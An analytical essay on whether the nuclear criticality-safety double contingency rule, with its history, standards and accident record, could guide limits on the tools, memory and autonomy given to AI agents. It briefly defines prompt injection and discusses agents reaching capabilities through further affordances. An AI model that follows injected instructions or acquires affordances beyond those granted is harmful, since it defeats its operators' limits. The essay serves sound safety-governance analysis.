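# Can the Nuclear Double Contingency Rule Guide Limits on What AI Agents Are Given?

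## The nuclear double contingency rule and the question it raises for AI agents

The double contingency rule is a recommendation in criticality safety, the practice of preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions in plants and laboratories. Engineers who follow it design a process so that an accident would need at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the rule in ANSI/ANS-8.1, the US standard for work with fissionable material outside reactors. US standards have included a version of it since 1964.

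The rule guards against criticality accidents, which are unintended self-sustaining chain reactions. These accidents usually do little damage to equipment, but the burst of radiation can kill people nearby. Idaho National Laboratory's *Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), a study guide for people who handle nuclear material, lists 22 such accidents in process plants between 1953 and 1999.

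People who run AI agents (AI models that act over many steps to complete a task) face a similar problem. They decide which tools an agent may use, what it may remember and how long it may work unattended. Each of these permissions can look harmless alone but be dangerous in combination with the others. Criticality engineers have dealt with this kind of problem in liquids and metals since the 1940s, and they have a rule for it. Whether the rule also works for software is an open question.

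### Chain reactions and the multiplication factor

Some heavy atoms, such as uranium-235, can split when they absorb a neutron. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, each of which may split another atom. Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many neutrons split more atoms, since some leak out of the material and others are absorbed by atoms that don't split.

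Engineers express the balance as the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of fission neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997), the notes of a training course at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an idealised example. Of 100 neutrons, 50 leak out, atoms capture 10 without splitting, and 40 cause fissions. At 2.5 new neutrons per fission, the next generation also numbers 100, so k is 1 and the system is critical, meaning that the reaction just sustains itself. If only 40 leak out and the other proportions stay the same, the remaining 60 produce 12 captures and 48 fissions, the next generation numbers 120, and k is 1.2.

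A system with k above 1 is supercritical, and the reaction grows from one generation to the next. In a case like the second one, the material overheats and shuts the reaction down in much less than a second, but by then most of the radiation has been released. Nobody can respond in that time, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

With k below 1 the system is subcritical and every chain dies out. It does not die at once, though. One starting neutron has k successors on average, those have k² successors, and so on, which makes the total, counting the first neutron,

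1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 therefore adds one neutron to the total, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99, an increase less than a tenth as large, adds 80. This makes approaching k = 1 dangerous, because someone who adds material in equal steps will see very little response for a long time and can't use those early steps to predict the effect of the next one.

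Tom McLaughlin, the course's main instructor, wanted people to examine which events could credibly happen to a system and whether any of them would bring k to 1. He disagreed that safety means keeping k below some number, and gave two counterexamples. Some universities keep rods of natural uranium in tanks of ordinary water, where k can exceed 0.98. No arrangement of those rods in water can reach 1, so the tanks need no criticality controls. At the other extreme, two pieces of material may each have a low k, but the single act of fitting them together may take the pair far past critical.

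### The conditions that plants control

Several physical conditions determine k, and Idaho National Laboratory teaches its staff eight of them.

| Condition | How it affects the chain reaction |
|---|---|
| Mass | More fissionable material gives each neutron more atoms to hit. |
| Enrichment | So does a larger share of the atoms that split most readily. |
| Density and concentration | Closer packing makes escape harder, and up to a point this raises k. |
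| Shape | Neutrons leak out of thin or narrow shapes more easily than out of compact ones. |
| Moderation | Light atoms, such as the hydrogen in water, slow neutrons down, and slow neutrons split some materials far more readily. |
| Reflection | Surrounding material bounces escaping neutrons back in. |
| Absorption | Some substances take up neutrons without splitting. |
| Interaction | Neutrons that leave one vessel enter another. |

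One material can affect more than one of these conditions. Water slows neutrons when it is mixed into the material and reflects them when it is around the outside. The human body is also a good reflector, so a worker who leans over a vessel changes its k a little. Neutron absorbers also reflect some neutrons, so the laboratory tells its staff to be cautious about adding one to a system that is barely subcritical.

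Interaction is the condition that matters most for a comparison with AI agents. Many vessels in a plant are safe because of their shape, which is narrow enough for most neutrons to escape through the walls. This protection depends on the escaped neutrons causing no further fissions. If a second vessel is close by, some of the neutrons that escape from each vessel enter the other and cause fissions there.

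Suppose two identical vessels each have k = 0.8 in isolation, so each neutron leads to an average of 0.8 new neutrons in the same vessel. If the vessels are close enough that each neutron also leads, through leakage, to an average of 0.2 new neutrons in the other vessel, the total is 1.0 and the pair is critical. An inspector who tested each vessel separately would have correctly found both subcritical.

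Schlesser compares the effect to the fuel rods of a reactor, where one rod or even many rods are subcritical but the full set is a working core. Plants limit the contents of each container and how much may stand on a shelf or floor, and they keep the containers apart, because safety depends on the empty space around a container as well as on the container itself.

### One requirement and one recommendation

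People tend to treat two provisions of ANSI/ANS-8.1 as one. ANS (2026) quoted both in a reply to an inquiry about ANSI/ANS-8.10, a companion standard for operations behind shielding and confinement. The quoted wording comes from the 2014 edition of ANSI/ANS-8.1, which ANS reaffirmed in 2023.

The first is process analysis. Before anyone begins a new operation with fissionable material or changes an existing one, it "shall be determined" that "the entire process will be subcritical under both normal ...". In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, so a plant that has not done this analysis does not comply.

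The second, double contingency, is a recommendation that process designs "should incorporate sufficient factors of safety" so that a criticality accident would require "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". ANS lists it as one of seven technical practices that help a plant meet the process analysis requirement. The companion standard lets managers lower the minimum from two changes to one where shielding and confinement protect people.

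McLaughlin thought the profession had its priorities backwards. In a 1995 essay that Schlesser's volume reprints, he complained of "fuss and confusion" over double contingency and ranked it below the requirement to stay subcritical. He traced the wording to the 1964 standard, whose drafters meant it as a guide to the proper degree of protection. Later editions added the "shall" provision.

American law is stricter than the standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, requires new facilities and new processes to adhere to double contingency, as explained in its *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005). In the same guidance, the NRC allows exceptions where strict adherence is impracticable but expects them to be exceedingly rare. A separate regulation on spent fuel, NRC's *Criteria for nuclear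 criticality safety*, also imposes the two-change requirement and describes the changes as "concurrent or sequential". On 18 June, NRC (2026) proposed sweeping revisions to its fuel-cycle rules, so some of this wording may soon change, and anyone relying on it should check the text in force.

This is usually shortened to the rule that no single credible change may cause an accident. That rule follows from the process analysis requirement alone. If one credible change could make a process critical, the state after that change would be a credible abnormal condition in which the process is not subcritical, which the requirement forbids. Double contingency implies nearly the same rule, since a design in which an accident requires two changes can survive any one of them. McLaughlin read double contingency as a ban on controls that would let any credible single failure lead to an accident.

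The shorthand is fine as a summary but too weak as a test. Suppose two faults together would cause an accident, and each occurs about once a month. The process passes because no single change is enough to cause the accident, but eventually the faults will coincide. Process analysis excludes this design because the combination is credible. NRC staff consider a chain of deviations credible if they are independent but not unlikely, or if the failures are related. Hugh Paxton, a member of the committee behind the 1964 standard, had already written in 1972 that the rule should cover both kinds of chain.

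The shorthand also drops the adjectives "unlikely", "independent" and "concurrent", which contain much of the rule's meaning. On the NRC reading, a change is unlikely if staff expect it rarely or never in the lifetime of the plant. Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more probable. The word "concurrent" misleads people, because the changes need not happen at the same moment. The effect of the first only has to persist until the second occurs. A fault that goes unnoticed for a year therefore counts as one of the two contingencies for that whole year.

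The rule counts changes in process conditions, which people also confuse with safeguards. Ensuring that an accident requires two changes may take one safeguard, two, or more, depending on the process. Most processes have several routes to criticality, and each route needs its own protection. McLaughlin warned against "simply counting contingencies and stopping at two". Paxton wrote more bluntly that such a subjective rule does little more than establish a point of view. Much of the subjectivity comes from the word "credible", which the standard leaves undefined and which also causes disputes.

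### What people give an AI agent

An AI model by itself turns an input into an output, usually text. An agent does everything else through things that developers and users have connected to it. An affordance is anything people give an AI system that expands what it can do, such as a tool, stored memory, network access or permission to act without being asked.

A tool is an interface through which the model acts on other software, for instance to search the web, run code or send a message. Memory is information that the system stores and can use later, in the same task or another one. Scaffolding is the software around the model that plans steps, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model. Autonomy is the freedom to act without a person's approval at each step. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines agents by their autonomy, as systems that can pursue complex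 goals "with limited direct supervision". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adds that agents can interact with outside services and other agents for long periods without human intervention.

Prompt injection is a hazard in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, to redirect what the agent does. The agent may come across this material during its ordinary work, on a web page or in a message.

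The gap between what a model can do and what a deployed system can do is the counterpart of the gap between one vessel and a room full of them. The most careful vocabulary for it comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They separate three things:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine.
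- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it is able to obtain from where it stands.

A chatbot in cold storage, not loaded to run, has the absolute capability to chat but no contextual capabilities. A model that cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has addition as a reachable capability, because it can find an online calculator. New affordances expand a model's contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute ones, so testing the model without them cannot show that the deployed system is safe. Reachable capabilities are the troublesome kind, and they have no good parallel in a nuclear plant, where equipment does not acquire more equipment by itself.

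Sharkey and colleagues use "affordance" a little more narrowly than the definition above. They treat databases that a model consults, and some of the prompts that steer it, as parts of the system itself. The difference matters little for setting limits, since people can withhold these parts as well as affordances. Their main policy recommendation is that any proposed change to a system's affordances should undergo an audit, including a risk assessment. Process analysis has a similar trigger, since it applies before an operation starts and again before it changes.

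A simple example shows how the nuclear rule would apply. An office assistant is helping to plan a surprise party, and the guest of honour must not find out. The secret is safe if the assistant can read the planning notes but cannot contact anyone, or if it can write to the whole office but has never seen the notes. If it has both affordances, one mistake with a mailing list can spoil the party. An organiser who followed double contingency would look for an arrangement in which that mistake was not enough, perhaps by having the mail server hold anything addressed to the guest of honour until the day has passed. The secret would then leak only if the assistant used a wrong address and the mail server also failed. The organiser would still need to establish whether those two failures are unlikely and independent.

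### Nuclear safety as a model for AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few of them concern what happens inside a processing plant. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into four areas. Three are the early history of the technology, strategy between states, and international institutions and agreements. Only the fourth, domestic safety regulation, touches on how engineers keep a hazardous process under control, and Hatz describes this area as relatively new. Her review mentions neither criticality safety nor double contingency.

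Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, changes fast and serves a vast range of purposes. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and bolder policy ideas even if the two domains are not much alike. The reply is fair, but it gives only limited support for borrowing a working rule. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and applying double contingency to AI agents would be a direct transfer.

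AI researchers have so far borrowed mostly general ideas from safety engineering. One is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases for the most capable AI systems and traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts the practice of ranking mitigations by how effectively they reduce risk, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites standards for the safety systems of nuclear power stations.

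The closest concept to double contingency in this literature is defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for advanced AI and uses the NRC's definition, which says that "no single layer, no matter how robust", should be relied on alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion, compared with one in a hundred for a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. The figure for ten safeguards assumes that the failures are independent and that harm occurs only if all ten fail.

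That proviso separates the two ideas. Defence in depth adds layers of protection, while double contingency starts from a possible accident and counts how many unrelated things would have to change before it could happen. US regulations for new nuclear facilities require both separately. Ee and colleagues retell a case that shows why the difference matters. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms, and the fall and the break-up of the aircraft disabled three. Four mechanisms are generous protection if we count layers, but much less if we count independent changes, because a single crash disabled most of them.

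Other writers have approached the problem of combined affordances without using the nuclear rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on safety engineering, which treats a system's safety as a result of how its parts interact. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* argues that regulators still oversee agents one operation at a time and that nobody has asked the industry to show that its permissions work when judged by outcomes. An engineer would make the same complaint about an inspector who tests vessels one at a time.

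As of December 2026, two searches had found no published work that applies double contingency to the affordances of AI agents. The second covered a preprint archive and the open web. Two searches are weak evidence that no such work exists, and somebody may have used the idea under another name. The second search did find *Governance by Design* (2026), which discusses "double contingency" among AI agents, but it uses the phrase in the sociologist Talcott Parsons's sense, where two parties each act on expectations about the other. *NuHF Claw* (2026) brings AI agents into the control rooms of nuclear power plants and warns that giving them unconstrained authority to act would violate defence in depth. It applies that nuclear principle to protect a reactor from an agent, and does not address how to choose an agent's affordances in other settings.

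## What the record of criticality accidents shows

Plants have handled fissionable material in quantity since the 1940s, so there is a long record to check the double contingency rule against. The standard account of that record is *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan et al., 2000), a Los Alamos report by Tom McLaughlin and five American and Russian colleagues. McLaughlin thought the profession made too much of double contingency. The report describes 60 criticality accidents, of which 22 were process accidents and 38 happened in research reactors or experiments. It leaves out large power reactors.

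The two groups are kept separate because the people in them do different things. Plant operators are supposed to keep their processes well away from criticality. They are usually not experts in it, and they may work within arm's reach of a vessel that could go critical. Experimenters approach criticality on purpose, and most are experts who work behind shielding or at a distance.

| Place | Dates | Accidents | Deaths |
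|---|---|---|---|
| **Process accidents** | **1953–1999** | **22** | **9** |
| Mayak, Russia | 1953–1968 | 7 | 5 |
| Siberian Chemical Combine, Russia | 1961–1978 | 4 | 0 |
| Electrostal, Russia | 1965 | 1 | 0 |
| Novosibirsk, Russia | 1997 | 1 | 0 |
| Idaho Chemical Processing Plant, US | 1959, 1961, 1978 | 3 | 0 |
| Oak Ridge, US | 1958 | 1 | 0 |
| Los Alamos, US | 1958 | 1 | 1 |
| Hanford, US | 1962 | 1 | 0 |
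| Wood River Junction, US | 1964 | 1 | 1 |
| Windscale, UK | 1970 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokai-mura, Japan | 1999 | 1 | 2 |
| **Reactors and experiments** | **1945–1997** | **38** | **12** |
| United States | 1945–1968 | 26 | 5 |
| Russia | 1953–1997 | 6 | 5 |
| Canada | about 1950, 1952 | 2 | 0 |
| Yugoslavia | 1958 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1960 | 1 | 0 |
| Belgium | 1965 | 1 | 0 |
| Argentina | 1983 | 1 | 1 |

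The people who died in the 22 process accidents were within about a metre of them, according to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace*, a white paper by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee (2020). Three survivors lost limbs. None of the accidents damaged equipment, and only the one at Tokai-mura gave members of the public a measurable dose of radiation.

### Accidents since 1999

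The accident at Tokai-mura on 30 September 1999 happened as the review was about to go to press, and it seems to have been the last of its kind. Douglas Bowen, director of the criticality safety programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, still gave the total as 22 in a February 2026 talk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS hosts webinar on criticality safety standards* (2026).

A later explosion, on the White Sea on 8 August 2019, may belong with the reactor accidents. It killed seven Russians during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, told The Washington Times (2019) that the missile had undergone "a criticality accident". *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reported that Russia's state nuclear corporation said the accident involved "isotopic sources of fuel on a liquid propulsion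 unit". If DiNanno was right, the explosion killed more people than any of the 60 accidents in the review, but it has no bearing on how plants control their processes.

The absence of reports is weak evidence, because operators have hidden accidents before. In March 2007, the Japanese utility Hokuriku Electric Power admitted that it had concealed an unplanned chain reaction at its Shika 1 power reactor in June 1999. Three of the reactor's 89 control rods had moved out of position during a test, and the reaction lasted 15 minutes, according to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007). Japan's Atomic Energy Commission complained in *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance of Nuclear Energy* (2007) that such cover-ups undermine the industry's efforts to learn from its mistakes.

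The Soviet Union kept far more secret. Twenty of the 22 process accidents had happened by 1989, when the previous edition of the Los Alamos review came out. That edition covered eight of them, seven American and one British. The other 12 were Soviet, and McLaughlin and colleagues reconstructed them in the 1990s from original Russian notes and conversations with people who remembered them.

### What the process accidents have in common

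In 21 of the 22 process accidents, the fissionable material was in a solution or slurry. Mixing uranium or plutonium with water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. Liquids also end up in unintended places. As Bowen told the American Nuclear Society, they can leak from a narrow tank into something wider.

Roughly this happened at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge in June 1958. Workers were checking three narrow vessels for leaks by filling them with water, then draining them into a 55-gallon drum. Since the night before, uranium solution had been seeping through a valve from a neighbouring wing and collecting in one of the vessels. A night-shift supervisor had noticed solution where there should have been none, but the log had no record of it. When the workers opened the drain, the uranium solution ran ahead of the water into the drum, which, unlike the narrow vessels, could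 not hold it safely. An operator saw yellow-brown fumes, stepped back and then saw a blue flash. Eight people received significant doses.

The one accident with metal happened at the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1978. Staff there stored plutonium ingots in containers that could hold several, but the limit at this workstation was one ingot per container. A colleague helping an operator without written instructions put a second ingot into one of the containers. The operator did not check, and added a third and then a fourth. He later lost his arms up to the elbows. The plant had assumed that its staff were too skilled and disciplined to load a container with more than twice the permitted amount.

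No accident happened in storage or transport. McLaughlin and colleagues do not find this surprising, because storage is simple and easy to control, and transport rules require a degree of defence in depth that would be impractical inside a plant.

McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes behind each of the 22 process accidents. They attribute none to equipment failure alone, and none to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. The dominant cause each time was human, and Bowen goes further and calls human error the root cause in every case. McLaughlin and colleagues hold supervisors, senior managers and regulators, as well as operators, partly responsible for all 22.

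The earliest accident happened in March 1953 at Mayak, in a building with no criticality alarm. A staff physicist looked after criticality safety part-time, and the operators had no training in it. Two of them were moving plutonium solution between vessels when one vessel foamed and grew hot. They did not recognize this as a criticality accident, so they pumped the solution back, diluted it and carried on with their shift. Managers found out two days later when one of the men fell ill, and he eventually lost both legs.

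Most of the lessons in the review are practical. Plants should avoid wide vessels wherever concentrated solution might be present. Where they can't, they should watch closely for build-up. Important instructions and data should be in writing. Staff should keep track of all the material, have the authority to stop work, and know a process well enough to recognise an abnormal state. Equipment should be easy to operate. Supervisors and regulators should ask themselves, "When was the last time I saw the job being performed properly?"

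Other lessons concern what people do after the first burst of radiation. Many of the chain reactions died down and flared up again over minutes or hours, so alarms and quick evacuation saved lives. At Mayak in December 1968, a shift supervisor tricked the radiation controller into leaving, went back to the vessel alone and set off a larger burst, which killed him about a month later. The accident had begun with an improvised attempt, on his instructions, to bring a tank back below its plutonium limit. McLaughlin and colleagues advise managers to encourage staff to report such problems, and to put learning from them ahead of punishment.

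None of these lessons is stated in terms of double contingency. The closest is a suggestion to use duplicate controls and several checks on operators' actions where hardware could fail unnoticed.

### Two slips of the hand at Los Alamos

In two of the experiments, one slip was enough to cause an accident. On 21 August 1945 an experimenter at Los Alamos was stacking tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2 kg sphere of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the sphere, so each one brought it closer to critical. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from his neutron counters that it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, and the brick slipped and landed on the centre. He pushed it off at once, but he received a dose of about 510 rem and died 28 days later. A guard in the building received about a tenth of that dose.

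On 21 May 1946 another experimenter used the same sphere, this time inside two beryllium shells, to demonstrate the technique to colleagues. He held the upper shell by a hole in its top and propped up one edge with the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. He probably reopened it within half a second. He died nine days later, and the other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

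These accidents were simpler than any process accident in the review because someone who builds a nearly critical assembly by hand is one brick away from an accident during normal work. Double contingency is meant to keep a plant much further from one.

The contrast depends partly on how people count causes. If investigators wrote up the 1945 accident as they do process accidents, they could list several causes: the man was working by hand, at arm's length, with no colleague to check him, and he carried a heavy brick directly over the plutonium. But it still took only one change to make the assembly critical.

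Later experimenters at Los Alamos worked from a quarter of a mile away, which according to Hugh Paxton made their mistakes harmless. In February 1951, a safety device started a burst it was meant to prevent when it lifted one piece of uranium out of a water tank so fast that the moving water swung the piece towards another. In April 1952, a team assembled 11 uranium plates, which was too many, because two people had independently made a calculation error. The finding that no accident came from a faulty calculation therefore holds only for process accidents.

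### How the accident rate fell

For about the first decade of work with significant quantities, there were no reported process accidents. Around 1960, by the reckoning of McLaughlin and colleagues, Russia and the United States each had about one a year. After the mid-1960s the rate fell by a factor of about ten, to roughly one every ten years. The dates of the accidents give these counts:

| Years | Russia | United States | Elsewhere |
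|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1966–1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2000–early 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Worldwide, there were 15 criticality accidents in the nine years to 1965 and six in the next 34 years. The rate fell by a factor of nine or ten, from 1.7 a year to about 0.18, or about one every six years. The figure of "one every ten years" is correct only for Russia.

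The rate may have fallen again since. If it had stayed at 0.18 a year, four or five more accidents would be expected by early 2026, but none has been reported. If accidents occur at random, the chance of none in that time at that rate is about 1%. Plants have probably become even safer or do less of this work, unless somebody has kept an accident secret.

The best documented of several explanations for the big drop in the 1960s is the change in vessel shape. Before their first accident, the Russian plants used wide vessels almost everywhere to maximise production. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them with vessels of safer shape. The timing matches the drop, and the physics supports the explanation, because a narrow vessel protects even people who ignore a limit or have never heard of it. The protection isn't complete, since the 1997 accident at Novosibirsk involved vessels that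 were narrow by design.

McLaughlin and colleagues also give credit to managers, who began to take criticality seriously and paid for full-time specialists and for measurements of how much material makes a given vessel critical. Written guidance appeared over the same years, with the first compilations of data in the late 1950s and the first national standards in the mid-1960s.

The NCSD Education Committee credits a longer list of factors, including the standards, more rigorous hazard assessment, more robust design, shared lessons, better oversight, a questioning attitude and more formal operating procedures. The list covers nearly everything the profession did. Criticality specialists wrote both accounts and gave much of the credit to their own profession.

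The United States had six process accidents between 1958 and July 1964, the year the double contingency rule entered a US standard, and has had only one since. But the accident rate in Russia fell at nearly the same time, and the American standard did not apply there, so it is hard to credit much of the improvement to one American recommendation. Written rules may still have helped more generally, because other countries were developing similar guidance in parallel.

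A bigger problem is that we can't calculate an accident rate per operation from these counts, because the review doesn't give the number of operations that went safely. Six accidents would be an excellent record over a million transfers of solution but a terrible one over a thousand. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that accidents rose around 1960 because production grew faster than attention to safety. By the same logic, if production later shrank, accidents would have become rarer even if safety hadn't improved.

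The accident counts can't show how much double contingency achieved by itself, because the new vessels, the specialists and the standards all arrived within about ten years of one another. The record has no comparison between plants that adopted the rule and otherwise similar plants that did not. Anyone who borrows the rule for AI agents therefore has to rely on the reasoning behind it.

### Several causes and two contingencies

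The details of the process accidents mostly don't support the view that plants already met the rule in practice and had accidents only when two unlikely things coincided. The finding that every accident had several causes looks like better evidence for the rule because it suggests that no single failure was ever enough to cause one.

One reason for caution is hindsight, since investigators working backwards from an accident can nearly always find more than one thing that might have gone differently. McLaughlin and colleagues call their own search for lessons "necessarily subjective", because the reports seldom recorded what the operators had been thinking. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999), a conference paper on the 21 accidents before Tokai-mura, concludes that the physical descriptions are also too sparse to justify detailed modelling, although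 hand calculations confirm that the reported conditions are credible.

More importantly, a cause is not the same as a contingency. The review lists seven contributing factors for the accident at the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant in October 1978. The accident happened in a column where aluminium nitrate solution washed impurities out of a solvent carrying uranium. At the right strength, the solution left nearly all the uranium in the solvent. Over about a month, water leaking through a valve diluted the solution to roughly a tenth of that strength, and it began to take up uranium as well. The plant fed this solution back into an earlier column, so the uranium circulated and accumulated. The amount in the washing column grew from less than 1 kg to about 10 kg.

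Staff had several chances to notice the dilution. One density alarm was out of order, and nobody had installed another shown on the plant's drawings. A chart recorder had run out of paper, and operators were not taking the samples the procedure required. These failures all mattered, but they were all failures to notice a single change.

The plant's safety analysts had considered that change in 1974. They recognised that dilute nitrate was dangerous but wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the nitrate to stop flowing. They therefore believed the process needed two changes to go critical, when it needed only one. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that equipment failure was at most a minor factor in every process accident. That is hard to accept here, since a leaking valve started the sequence.

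The operator in the April 1957 accident at Mayak, who died twelve days later, had broken no criticality rule. The plant limited each batch to 800 g of uranium, and staff could start the next batch as long as less than 5% of the material, or 40 g for a full batch, was unaccounted for. Nobody added up the missing amounts. After the accident, investigators found 3.06 kg of uranium-235 in one vessel, much of it as a hard crust. About 85 full batches could have left that much behind within the 5% tolerance. Two months before the accident, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning of the vessels with an acid rinse, partly to protect workers from contamination. Investigators identified several contributing factors, but the uranium built up gradually during ordinary work, without any sudden or unlikely event.

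In other cases several failures had the same cause. In July 1961 breakdowns halved the supply of liquid nitrogen at the Siberian Chemical Combine, which used it to freeze uranium hexafluoride out of a gas stream. Staff stopped cooling some of the cylinders and poured nitrogen over others by hand, close to the thermometers, which then read too low. Uranium that should have frozen passed through and collected in the oil of a vacuum pump, where the accident happened. An air leak a few days earlier had added to the load and may have been a separate event. The other failures all followed from the nitrogen shortage, so they should not be counted as independent.

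The clearest coincidence in the record may be an accident at the same site in January 1963. A supervisor wrote down a uranium content ten times too low. A later check on the solution should have exposed the mistake, but the laboratory telephoned the result for a different vessel, which happened to hold solution ten times weaker. The two errors seem to have been independent, but it is less clear that they were unlikely. The plant allowed two formats for reporting uranium content, which made copying errors easier to make, and another telephone mix-up contributed to an accident at Mayak in 1965.

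At Windscale in August 1970, a single hidden condition defeated two limits at once. Each batch contained about 300 g of plutonium, half the minimum that can go critical, and the solution was too dilute to go critical in any quantity. But the staff didn't know that about 39 litres of solvent had been sitting in a transfer vessel, possibly for as long as two years. A deep trap in the pipe below, meant to stop contamination from flowing back, kept the solvent there. Plutonium passes from a watery solution into this solvent, so passing batches left some behind, until the solvent held more than 2 kg.

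The chain reaction at Windscale lasted less than ten seconds, and nobody received a significant dose. Investigators needed a transparent model of the vessel to see how the liquids had been arranged inside it. McLaughlin and colleagues say the case illustrates how impractical it is to calculate the probability of a criticality accident in a specific process. If they are right, people who apply double contingency have to judge for themselves which changes are unlikely. Such judgments can be wrong, as the staff at Windscale had thought their controls were very effective.

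## Deciding what must not happen and measuring how near a system is to it

Before judging which changes are unlikely, people have to decide what those changes must not lead to. In a plant this is easy, because the accident begins when k reaches 1. In the US, the NRC wrote a separate requirement for criticality so that no plant could permit a chain reaction merely because workers' doses would stay under the legal thresholds.

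People who set limits for AI agents have to decide for themselves what must not happen, and then find out how close a system is to it. Plants that handle fissile material have a well-developed method for measuring how close a system is to criticality.

### How a plant measures its distance from an accident

Plant staff can show that a process is subcritical by using published limits or handbook data, but they often calculate k with a computer program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* explains how far to trust such a calculation. The commission has since moved this guidance into its standard review plan for fuel-cycle plants.

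Staff start by running the program on past experiments that resemble their process. The experimenters brought each assembly to the critical point, so its true k is known to be almost exactly 1. The average difference between the program's answers and the true values is the bias:

bias = calculated k − true k

If the program gives an average of 0.99, the bias is −0.01, and staff have to correct for it because the program makes processes look safer than they are. If it gives 1.01, the error is on the safe side, but the NRC doesn't let the plant relax its limit, because the plant would be relying on an error it may not understand.

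The plant then sets an upper limit on calculated k:

upper limit = average calculated k for the experiments − uncertainty in that average − minimum margin

Suppose the average is 0.99, its uncertainty is 0.01 and the minimum margin is 0.05. The limit is then 0.93. The calculated k of the process, plus the uncertainty in that calculation, must not exceed this limit even in the worst credible conditions.

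The minimum margin allows for errors that nobody has identified. The NRC has generally accepted 0.05 for plants that handle low-enriched uranium, and it tells reviewers never to accept less than 0.02. The underlying nuclear data are usually uncertain by at least 1 or 2%, and errors discovered in the programs have shifted k by about as much. The NRC rejects purely statistical arguments for a particular margin because the statistics may not capture every error.

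A plant can use a smaller margin if it has better evidence, such as experiments nearly identical to its process. Where few relevant experiments exist, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects larger margins. Software can score the similarity between an experiment and a process as a correlation. NRC staff treat 0.95 as very high and don't accept a score below 0.90 as proof of high similarity. If a plant has to extrapolate more than 10% beyond its data, it should add experiments.

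Double contingency also affects how much margin a plant needs. A plant may use a less strict k limit for an abnormal condition than for normal work if at least one unlikely change has to happen first and staff would promptly notice and correct it. If two such changes have to happen first, the plant doesn't need to show that the condition is subcritical.

However, as McLaughlin argued, a low k does not by itself make a process safe. The NRC's guidance therefore distinguishes the margin of subcriticality, which is how far k is below its critical value, from the margin of safety, which is how far a physical condition can change before the system becomes critical. In the NRC's example, a vessel of dry uranium oxide powder has a large margin of subcriticality but may have a very small margin of safety, because adding water may be enough to make it critical.

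An AI model that scores poorly on a test without tools may be in the same position as the dry powder.

### The thresholds AI companies use

AI companies mostly define their lines as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds for each area. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. The framework may soon change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is revising it.

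The rewrite followed tests of a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", including finding unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. The threshold therefore concerns the model together with tools that somebody might give it.

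OpenAI also tests more than the bare model. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers ChatGPT agent, which combines a browser, a terminal and access to users' files. The card reports that testers used scaffolding, different prompts and, where relevant, custom training, including a version of the model trained to be purely helpful. In these cases OpenAI left a margin as a precaution but did not quantify it. It announced the Astra finding while it was still unsure, and it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence.

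Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds.

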